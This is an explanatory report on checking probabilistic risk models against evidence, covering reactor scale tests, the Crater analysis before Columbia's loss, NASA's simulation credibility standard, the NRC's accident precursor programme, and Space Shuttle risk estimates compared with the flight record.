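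Engineers would not break the main pipe of a working power plant to test a computer code, so they built smaller facilities. In tests that began in late 1970 with an apparatus called Semiscale in Idaho, most of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break before it reached the electrically heated core. AEC officials objected that the apparatus was too unlike a real reactor for the result to apply to one. A later Idaho facility, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, had a nuclear core and roughly a sixtieth of the volume of a commercial plant. In its first nuclear test of a large break, in 1978, water cooled the fuel earlier than the codes had predicted. Specialists then argued about whether the temperature sensors attached to the fuel rods had contributed to the cooling.

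Shrinking a reactor changes how it behaves. Designers of test facilities often keep the full height, because height drives the natural circulation of water, and divide the volume and power by N. The diameter of a cylindrical vessel then shrinks by √N, so each litre of water touches √N times as much wall. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility had 1/48 of the volume of the plant it represented, which makes this factor about seven. Heat stored in the steel therefore warms the water more than it would in the plant. Reducing the height as well would ease this problem but distort the flows that gravity drives. Designers must choose which effects to preserve, and that choice is a modelling assumption about what matters in the accident.

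A code can match a small facility and still be wrong about a power plant. Full-scale tests in Mannheim, Germany, in the 1980s showed how this can happen. In small vessels, rising steam had swept much of the emergency water out through the break. At full size, the steam rose mostly on the side near the break and water ran down the far side towards the core, so more water got through than the small tests had suggested. This error was on the safe side, but the small tests alone could not have shown that. Engineers can reduce the risk by repeating an experiment in facilities of several sizes and checking whether the code's errors grow with size.

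The NEA has also organised exercises in which analysts from several countries simulate the same experiment, sometimes before seeing the results. Analysts using the same code have often got different answers because they divided the facility into different volumes or chose different options. Engineers call this the user effect. The NRC found much the same problem among its human reliability teams.

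### Foam 400 times larger than the tests

NASA relied on a much larger extrapolation from small tests in January 2003, after a piece of foam insulation broke off the Space Shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit. They used Crater, an equation for how deep a projectile digs into the tiles that protect the Shuttle from heat:

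p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The equation dates from 1966, when Apollo engineers used it for tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adapted it to the Shuttle. For projectiles of the same shape, the predicted depth is proportional to size.

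| Quantity | Range for which Crater was valid | *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the range tested, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. Engineers had never tested larger pieces because they did not believe any could hit the Shuttle. The tests also used single tiles rather than groups of tiles as installed on the wing.

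Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which suggested that hot gas could burn through the aluminium underneath during re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and because its equation ignored the tile's stronger lower layer. Both points were true, but nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage from projectiles larger than those tested. The engineer who ran Crater had been trained on it but had used it only twice before. Despite having doubts about using it for this impact, the engineer did not consult the more experienced group that had previously done or supervised such work.

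The engineers made a similar judgement about the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon rather than tile. A related formula, calibrated with small pieces of ice in 1984, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the 15 paths they considered, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that it would not penetrate, although some of them were uncomfortable with the extrapolation. According to the board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the foam had critically damaged the leading edge. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

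The fatal damage was not to the tiles, so the accident did not show that Crater's prediction about them was right. The mistake was to treat a result from outside the tested range as a known overestimate instead of a reason to get more evidence. The engineers wanted images of the wing from orbit, but managers declined to request them, and nobody fully explained to those managers how uncertain the analysis was.

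### NASA's credibility scale

NASA traces its present rules for simulations to the *Columbia* investigation, which called for better development, documentation and operation of models across the agency. The result was NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008), also known as NASA-STD-7009. It scored a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors:

- verification, meaning whether the program solves its equations correctly
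- validation against the real system
- the quality of the input data
- the uncertainty of the results
- the sensitivity of the results to changes in the inputs
- the model's history of use
- the management of the model
- the qualifications of the people using it

Crater would have done poorly on several of these in January 2003, because it had not been validated for the case and its user had little experience.

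The scale rates results and how rigorously people produced them, on the premise that more rigorous work is generally more credible. The standard states that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility" itself (quoted in a presentation by NASA, 2010). The scores are only rankings, so a 4 does not mean twice as much trust as a 2. Half of NASA's ten centres objected to adopting the standard in 2008.

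The standard also did not force anyone to run a test. NASA's software handbook notes that six requirements in an earlier version only obliged engineers to document what they had done, even if that was nothing. This is a weak safeguard against using a poor model, but a decision-maker would at least learn that nobody had tested it.

The current version is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). According to the software company ESRD, the standard's scores now fall into two groups, one for the model's capability and one for a particular set of results. This separates a good model from a good use of it, the distinction that mattered for Crater. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the top score for validation requires all of a model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. A reactor PRA cannot reach that level for core damage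 frequency, though some of its parts might. The accompanying handbook, NASA (2026), adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

### Simulations inside a risk assessment

Engineers now use simulations to supply inputs to a PRA when failure records are scarce, and these simulations need validating too. Bui and colleagues' simulation of cracks in diesel generators, for example, combined parts with different kinds of support. The crack calculations used standard engineering methods, with material properties fitted to the type of brass in the coupling. The chance of a crew making an imperfect repair came partly from a human reliability method called IDHEAS-ECA. The NRC and EPRI began developing the IDHEAS approach to reduce disagreement between analysts like that seen at Halden.

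The result depended mostly on that repair estimate, so comparing predicted repairs with actual ones could have improved it a good deal, while more laboratory tests of brass would have done little. A sensitivity analysis can direct testing to the parts of a model that matter most.

Bui and colleagues judge the simulation as a whole by comparing its upper and lower limits with acceptance criteria set in advance. For example, if a decision would be the same for any common-cause share below 5 percent, and the upper limit is 1 percent, the simulation is precise enough. But this tests only whether the calculated uncertainty is small enough for the decision. If the model omits a cause of joint failures, both limits may be too low, and the simulation will pass anyway.

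### Rules for a useful test

Analysts should record their predictions, and how they will score them, before seeing any results. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it forecast how often its model GPT-5.4 would misbehave. The test must also be hard enough for a bad risk model to fail. The Halden organisers learned most from the actions that many crews failed, because when no crew fails, almost any low predicted failure rate fits the results.

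Analysts should report the tested range of every important input alongside the results. Crater would have looked suitable if they had checked only the foam's speed and density. If a decision depends on conditions outside the tested range, a claim that the model is cautious needs new evidence, and the analyst should widen the uncertainty until someone has collected it.

At least two teams should apply the method separately, and the organisers should compare the teams' reasoning as well as their numbers. If only one team takes part, a good score shows only how well that team did with the method, and different staff may not do as well. Shortly before *Columbia*'s last flight, Boeing moved responsibility for Crater from its experienced group in California to its Houston office, and that flight was the first without the California engineers' direct involvement.

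## Checking reactor models against near misses and accidents

Simulators and experiments reproduce only the accidents that engineers think of testing. Working reactors also produce combinations of failures that nobody planned, and nearly all of these end without an accident. Engineers call such an event a precursor if further failures would have turned it into an accident. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so analysts can use them to check a PRA against experience without waiting for a meltdown.

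Since 1979, the NRC has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to check reactor models against near misses and accidents. Lewis's group had recommended this the year before, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the work urgent.

### From event reports to an accident frequency

US law requires nuclear plant owners to report any event in which a plant departed from the terms of its licence or a safety function failed or deteriorated. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, says that owners almost always comply, because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe.

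Analysts then screen the reports. For the first study, contractors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory read short abstracts of about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for detailed review and classified 169 as precursors. An event qualified if it disabled a function the plant would need in an accident, weakened more than one such function, or was an unusual fault that could start an accident, such as a total loss of grid power.

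Next, the analysts place each precursor on an event tree. They count whatever failed in the real event as failed and give everything else its ordinary probability of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. If equipment was broken but no accident had begun, they also multiply by the chance that a fault would have started one while the equipment was out of action.

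The first study took its failure probabilities from the event reports where it could. Minutes from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, ACRS (1983), include an example. The reports contained eight failures of the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators. The analysts counted a failure as 0.1 if operators could easily have corrected it from the control room, 0.5 if they could have corrected it at the equipment, and 1 if they could not have corrected it in time. Dividing the total, 6.1, by an estimated 5,624 occasions when the system had to start gave a failure probability of about 1.1 in 1,000.

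Finally, the analysts add up the scores of the precursors, p₁ to pₙ, and divide by the number of reactor-years, T:

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

The PRA for the reactor with two diesel generators predicted 14 core-damaging accidents per million years. If the grid fails while both generators are in working order, the probability of core damage is 0.0014 × 0.2, or 0.00028. If one generator is out of service for maintenance, the other fails with probability 0.021 (0.02 on its own plus 0.001 for bad fuel), and the probability of core damage rises to 0.021 × 0.2, or 0.0042.

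Suppose there are five grid failures in 100 reactor-years, as the PRA predicts, and one happens while a generator is under maintenance. The scores add up to 4 × 0.00028 + 0.0042, or about 0.0053 over the 100 reactor-years, which is 53 accidents per million reactor-years. Every failure rate matches the PRA, but this estimate is nearly four times the PRA's because the PRA ignored maintenance. The estimate also depends heavily on one event, which may have been bad luck.

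### Why the first estimate was so high

The first report, published in 1982, estimated that severe core damage had occurred at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison gives the figure as 2.3 per 1,000, which is 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) sent a summary to the boards ruling on new reactor licences because the estimate was so much higher than earlier ones. He added that the estimate was a contractor's assessment, not the NRC's position.

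Yet the same report said that many of its rates for first faults and safety-system failures were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. Their rates for loss of grid power were almost identical, at 0.041 and 0.04 a year.

Part of the explanation is that errors multiply along an accident path, so if three rates are each three times too low, the result is 27 times too low. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), the NRC research office's account of the dispute, reports that analysts put the precursor rates into ordinary event trees, ignoring which failures had actually coincided. For pressurised water reactors, they got 6.7 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, already 13 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

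Most of the rest came from three events in which failures coincided. Three Mile Island scored 1 because its core was damaged. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry scored 0.39, and a 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant in California scored 0.25. At Rancho Seco, a dropped light bulb cut power to many of the instruments, and the power loss stopped the main supply of water to the steam generators. The faulty instruments also wrongly showed that the generators had enough water, so operators were slow to start the backup supply and the generators boiled dry. These three events account for about 84 percent of the upper estimate.

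In each case the failures were connected. Minogue attributed the significant differences between the two methods mainly to common-cause failures and subtle interactions that PRAs could not then model. Reviewers had found the same weakness in the control-rod calculation, but now real events showed how much it could matter.

The total was much less certain than the ranking of events. The study covered 432 reactor-years, so counting Three Mile Island as one damaged core and ignoring the other 168 precursors gives 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, the same figure that Sattison reports. The report's preface said the estimate could be two to three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high. If it was a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would be below the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

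### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that it overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of 30. INPO argued that the study's simplified event trees left out equipment that could have helped, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. Figures from Minogue show that INPO and the analysts scored the three largest events very differently.

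| Event | Score in the precursor study | INPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

INPO scored Three Mile Island at 0.27 by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation in several countries. That would have been reasonable if INPO had also searched the additional years for precursors, but it did not. INPO also counted improvements that plants made after the accident, although the study was estimating the risk before those improvements.

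According to Minogue, the factor of 30 apparently came from comparing the sums of the scores without Three Mile Island. When the NRC calculated core damage frequencies from both sets of numbers in the same way, the frequencies differed by a factor of four to seven. The industry's criticism therefore reduced the gap between the PRA and experience, but with all the events included, INPO's numbers still gave 7.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, 15 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

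Another objection was that the study counted severe core damage, while the Reactor Safety Study counted core melts. Duke Power, a utility, thought the two measures differed by about a factor of ten. The objection is fair for the smaller precursors, but Three Mile Island counts under either definition.

Some of the scores were wrong. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin pointed out that the analysts had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed, and found that correcting the mistake would cut one event's score from 0.018 to 0.00012. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) still lists a 1971 loss of grid power at La Crosse as a significant precursor, with a score of 0.02.

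Other errors made the risk look too low. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the abstracts, they found four more precursors and estimated that they had caught about 83 percent of the total. They had also underrated an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and the crew cut back the emergency cooling. The analysts scored the event at only about one in 1,000 because the owner's report contained too little about the cutback. A precursor programme can underrate an event that closely resembles a later accident if the people reporting it do not recognise what was dangerous about it.

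In a May letter to NRC staff, ACRS (1983) supported continuing the programme but concluded that its method relied considerably on subjective opinion. The committee expected that analysts would still differ widely even if they used the same detailed event trees.

### Counting the same risk twice

The method also has a mathematical flaw that would inflate the total even if every event tree were perfect. Suppose the PRA for the two-generator plant is exactly right, so that 0.00028 of grid failures lead to core damage. The table shows the possible outcomes of a grid failure and the score each would receive.

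| Outcome | Share of grid failures | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators work | 95.9% | 0.00028 | 0.00027 |
| One generator fails on its own | 3.9% | 0.0042 | 0.00016 |
| Both fail, crew restores the grid in time | 0.11% | 0.2 | 0.00022 |
| Both fail, core damage follows | 0.028% | 1 | 0.00028 |

The last column adds up to 0.00094, more than three times the true figure. An analyst could get the right average by scoring accidents as 1 and everything else as 0, or by scoring every grid failure as 0.00028, whatever happened next. The precursor study mixed the two methods. It gave failures that happened a probability of 1, but where equipment had worked, it still counted the chance of failure.

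The study's analysts thought this might have made their result up to three times too high, and other NRC staff suspected a larger error. After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) makes the same objection to scoring Three Mile Island as 1. The relief valve could have closed, so the same initial fault would not always damage the core. But a lower score would replace the observed core damage with a model's estimate.

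### Results since Three Mile Island

The next study covered 1980 and 1981 and found 58 precursors, about as many per year as before. Their scores were lower, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, one-fourteenth of Sattison's figure for the 1970s.

Plants had improved, with more reliable backup water supplies and better procedures. But much of the drop reflects two years without another accident. Without the three largest events, the upper estimate for 1969 to 1979 would have been about 7 per 10,000, and the estimate would have fallen by a factor of four. The analysts had also begun to give crews partial credit for bleed and feed, which lowered the scores without any change in the events. Minogue concluded that risk had probably fallen, but that nobody could say with much confidence how far.

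Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. The programme has repeatedly changed its screening rules and replaced its models, and Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from its reports. The NRC was more confident in its 2024 description, reporting a statistically significant decline in the rate of precursors between 1969 and 2023 and saying that safety appears to have improved significantly. It also warned that early calculations may have exaggerated some scores and that early screening rules probably missed some precursors.

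The NRC now uses a separate model for each plant and counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on the 2024 list dates from 2002, when Davis-Besse's owner found cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel. Together with faults in the emergency cooling system, these problems scored 6 in 1,000.

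Recent events have been much milder. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and screening left 24 to analyse as possible precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The year before, there were 138 reports and 19 possible precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024). In October 2024, for example, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from the control room. Hunter calculated in *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) that the failure had raised the probability of core damage by 3 in a million.

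### Five damaged cores

By 2018 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, long enough to compare some PRA results with actual accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. This gives a rate of 3.3 damaged cores per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 10.

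A core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the usual international target for new plants, would predict only 0.15 damaged cores over the same period. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate would predict 0.75. The observed rate is slightly above 1 in 4,000, the top of that study's range, although the study covered only American reactors.

People disagree about which accidents to count. The next table shows how much the accident rate over the same 15,000 reactor-years depends on that choice.

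| What counts | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged core | 5 | 3.3 | about 1 in 2 million |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 2.0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| As above, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1.3 | 1 in 100 |
| Fukushima only, as one accident | 1 | 0.7 | 1 in 7 |

The last column assumes that accidents are independent, but the same tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. The first row therefore overstates the evidence against the lower rate, and the 95 percent interval is probably too narrow. An estimate of how many cores will be lost in future should still count all three damaged cores.

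Chernobyl's design was very different from that of Western reactors, so an estimate of Western risk can reasonably exclude the accident if it also excludes the years that reactors of that design have run. An estimate of the risk from the world's reactors as they were should include it.

*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves seven accidents at experimental and demonstration reactors between 1952 and 1969 out of the count because those reactors were small. It also leaves out accidents at military facilities and those that melted less than 1 percent of a commercial reactor's core, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France. These choices are defensible, but they all lower the accident rate.

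Owners try to fix the causes of every accident, so an analyst who removes each accident once its cause has been fixed will always end up with a clean record, however often new kinds of accident occur. This is a problem for the argument that Three Mile Island should be excluded because plants have changed since. In 1983 Minogue excluded that accident, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming that owners had fixed the causes, and found the remaining precursors roughly consistent with published PRAs. There was still a good case for treating Three Mile Island as out of date in 2010, the year before three cores melted at Fukushima for a different reason.

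A fairer approach is to discard the years before the change along with the accident. American reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years from 1980 onwards without core damage. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the core damage rate is then about 9 per 10,000 reactor-years, nine times the usual international limit for older plants. The record since 1980 is consistent with a large improvement but too short to demonstrate one on its own.

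The full record is strong evidence that the average accident risk of the world's reactors was higher than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It does not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, especially if Fukushima counts as one accident. With Fukushima counted that way, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would give about a 19 percent chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The record also does not show that any particular plant's PRA is wrong, because a few dangerous plants could account for most of the average.

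### What the models left out

A single accident or precursor can also reveal a path that is missing from a PRA. The Browns Ferry fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around cables passing through a wall. The fire burned the control cables of two reactors. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor power in the core and had to improvise to keep it cool.

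If a fault tree lists only the faults of each pump and valve, the loss of all these systems looks like a remarkable coincidence. The ACRS said the precursor programme had highlighted weaknesses in most PRAs, and it gave the fire and harmful actions by operators as examples. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models by 2017 and high winds by 2020, but in 2024 most of the models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. For those risks, its analysts rely on separate studies, including some by the plants' owners.

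At Fukushima, the most important omissions were the size of the tsunami and its effect on several reactors at once. Japanese PRAs at the time dealt mainly with faults that began inside the plant. Analysts also usually studied one reactor at a time, but the tsunami disabled cooling at three neighbouring reactors on the same day. If each of three reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage in a year, and the chances are independent, all three will suffer it in the same year about once in a million billion years.

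The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about ten kilometres to the south. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, so the operators could still monitor and control the reactors, and they prevented core damage. A precursor analysis would count this as a near miss at four reactors, which is much more accurate than the success that a record of accidents alone would show.

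Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 percent of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. How much risk the models missed depends on how those events score. If the missing events had average scores, adding them would raise the total by about 43 percent, a small correction by the standards of PRA. But a single event can dominate the total. In the first precursor study, the Browns Ferry fire alone scored more than most of the other precursors combined. The 30 percent also includes only omissions that events had already revealed.

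### Using a PRA to check a PRA

Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate that American reactors have had a core damage frequency of about 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years since 1980. They conclude that the precursors support current PRA estimates for US plants of less than 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, and perhaps as low as 1 per 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards.

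This is some evidence for the PRAs. If grid failures or broken generators were ten times as common as in the models, more of them would appear in the event reports, and the precursor estimate would rise. But the reports record only how an event began and which safeguards failed. The probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too comes from a PRA, so an error in that part of the model affects both estimates.

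If the analyst of the two-generator plant forgets the shared fuel tank, the PRA predicts 4 accidents per million years instead of 14. The same analyst would give an ordinary grid failure a 0.0004 × 0.2, or 0.00008, chance of leading to an accident. Five such failures in 100 reactor-years then give an estimate of 4 accidents per million years. This match appears to confirm the PRA, but both figures are too low by a factor of 3.5 because both leave out the tank.

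The circularity is weaker for events that come close to an accident, because less of their score comes from the model. If both generators fail and only the crew's response prevents core damage, the score depends on a single estimate, the 20 percent chance that the crew would have been too slow. If a routine test finds a broken valve, almost the whole score comes from the model. Most recent American precursors are like the broken valve. The better a plant's record, the more its precursor estimate depends on the PRA it is supposed to check.

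The scores are rougher still outside the United States. Wheatley and colleagues derived them from ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7 and gives a near miss at most a 3, however close it came to disaster. From these scores, they estimate a rate of about 1.1 per 10,000 reactor-years for northern and western Europe and Canada. They acknowledge that the method may not fully capture rare accidents more severe than a plant's designers planned for, such as Fukushima.

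Precursors are a more independent check on whether a PRA is complete. Suppose an analyst forgot to include the generators' shared fuel tank in the fault tree. If bad fuel then stopped both generators during a test, no path in the tree would match the event. Sattison treats such a mismatch as a sign that the model may be inadequate. The analyst could see that the tree needs another branch even without a reliable score for the event.

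## Checking spacecraft and aircraft estimates against the flight record

Rockets fail far more often than reactors, so engineers can check some rocket risk estimates by counting losses. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. *Challenger* broke up during launch on the 25th flight, in January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up during reentry on the 113th, in February 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68. Assuming the risk was the same on every flight, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Even the lowest risk in that range is far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA managers quoted in the early 1980s.

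### Why NASA gave up on probabilities

During the Apollo programme, NASA tried calculating the risk of accidents, and the results were dismal. One estimate implied that it would lose 30 astronauts for every three it brought back from the Moon. Managers decided that such numbers did more harm than good, and engineers went back to listing the ways each part could fail and the consequences, without probabilities. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that these lists identify many risks, but nobody can add them up or rank them reliably.

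NASA sent nine Apollo crews to the Moon, and all of them came home. With only a 1 in 11 chance of survival for each crew, the probability of that would have been less than one in a billion, so the estimate was clearly much too pessimistic. This seemed to vindicate the managers, but nine safe returns do not show that the flights were safe. NASA's inspector general has since put the risk to an Apollo crew at 1 in 10, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. At that risk, nine crews in a row would return about 39 percent of the time.

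NASA returned to estimating probabilities partly because it wanted to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of risk analysis for the Shuttle, give the example of the Galileo probe, for which NASA had to produce a quantitative study because of its plutonium fuel.

### The estimates before *Challenger*

The early Shuttle estimates differed by a factor of nearly 3,000. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list two of these estimates, both by outside analysts. In 1982 the firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later Weatherwax and Colglazier, who relied more on data, reviewed the failure estimates for missions carrying nuclear material and got about 1 in 35.

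NASA officials regularly put the risk of losing a Shuttle on any one launch at 1 in 100,000, according to The New York Times (2005). The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. In an appendix to the commission's report, he pointed out that if the officials' figure were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

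Feynman also looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed *Challenger*. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Since the record included the early flights of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle had two such boosters, so the risk per flight was twice as high.

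The table shows how well each estimate fits one loss in the first 25 flights.

| Estimated risk per flight | Whose estimate | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins, lower figure | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins, upper figure | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | NASA engineers | 22% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax and Colglazier | 52% |

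A single accident discredited the managers' figure, because it was about 2,000 times more likely under the 1 in 35 estimate than under theirs. The accident did little to settle whether the engineers' estimate or Weatherwax and Colglazier's was closer to the true risk. The managers also had evidence before the accident that should have worried them. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, in one case a third of the way through, and officials had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

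### Better models, lower numbers

After *Challenger*, NASA returned to PRA, but its estimates in the 1990s were still too low. Its first in-house study, in 1995, put the risk at 1 in 131, and an unpublished analysis in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. The 1995 study covered only the propulsion elements and three of the orbiter's systems, and only during ascent, entry and landing. It left out the time in orbit, where later analysts found the largest single risk, a strike by a tiny meteoroid or piece of space debris. The 1998 study did not integrate the Shuttle's main elements, and the foam strike that destroyed *Columbia* was an interaction between two of them.

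The flight record alone could not have exposed these errors. Of the 62 flights from 1996 onwards, one ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in that many flights would have been 38 percent if the risk per flight had been 1 in 131, and 23 percent even if it had been 1 in 234. The omissions in the 1990s studies are stronger evidence against them than the flight record is.

In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism to neglecting human causes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software and several checks had missed it. A model built from the failure rates of valves and engines would not include those mistakes. They proposed scoring a programme on a dozen kinds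 of human root cause instead. For one version of the Titan, their method gave a failure probability of 4.5 percent, against an actual rate of 6.7 percent. This is weak support for the method, because the actual rate is only one failure in 15 and the scores for individual causes were quite inaccurate.

The full-scope PRAs that NASA developed after *Columbia* put the risk between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. The 2009 version gave 1 in 85, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Hamlin and colleagues compared this with the two losses in 129 flights by then, or 1 in 65, and concluded that the model agreed closely with the flight history.

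This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The model described the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, with less foam coming off the tank, inspections in orbit and a plan for rescuing a stranded crew. Both losses happened before those changes, and the analysts knew about both when they built the model. A fair test would use only later flights, and all 22 flights after *Columbia* ended safely. The chance of 22 safe flights in a row is 77 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 85, and still 15 percent if it is 1 in 12.

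### Working out the old risk with the final model

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the finished PRA to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. For a series of key flights, starting with the first, it changed the model to match the Shuttle's design and operation at the time. This meant leaving out later fixes and including the full risk from the problems they had solved.

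*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports an estimated risk of 1 in 12 for the first shuttle flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, in February 2011. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a newspaper account that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of flying 24 times before its first loss, so the managers who took those 24 successes as proof of safety had been lucky.

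Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. Engineers often assume that a new system gets steadily safer with use, but the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40 percent, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35 percent.

Changes to the shuttle sometimes raised the risk. The first crews had ejection seats, and disabling them made later flights more dangerous. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk went up by about 80 percent. Nobody had intended this, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier flights would have predicted that the risk would fall.

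The reconstruction is a hindsight estimate that gives high probabilities to failed booster seals and foam strikes on early flights because those two things later destroyed Shuttles, so it cannot count as a successful prediction of either accident. Hindsight also shapes its estimates for smaller dangers. Orr describes a software error that froze all the primary flight computers during a simulated emergency landing in September 1981. The first Shuttle had already flown with that error, and no analyst could have put it into a model at the time. The reconstruction still omits any danger that nobody had discovered by 2011, so the true early risk could have been higher than 1 in 12.

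The rough size of the Shuttle's real risk could be estimated before *Challenger*, although the programme manager, John Shannon, said there was "no way to know at the time". He was right about many of the details. About two years before the accident, Weatherwax and Colglazier put the risk at 1 in 35, which was within a factor of four of the reconstruction. They had no better model of the Shuttle than NASA did, but they gave more weight to how often rockets had failed.

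### A margin for what the model leaves out

Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to measure how much a PRA is likely to miss. They took Hamlin's model of the early flights and lowered the probabilities of a booster failure and a debris strike to their most recent values, as if neither accident had happened. The risk of the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. They treated 1 in 42 as the known risk, which a detailed PRA could have found in 1981, and the rest of the 1 in 12 as unknown or underappreciated risk. Just before *Challenger*, the total risk was about five times the known risk.

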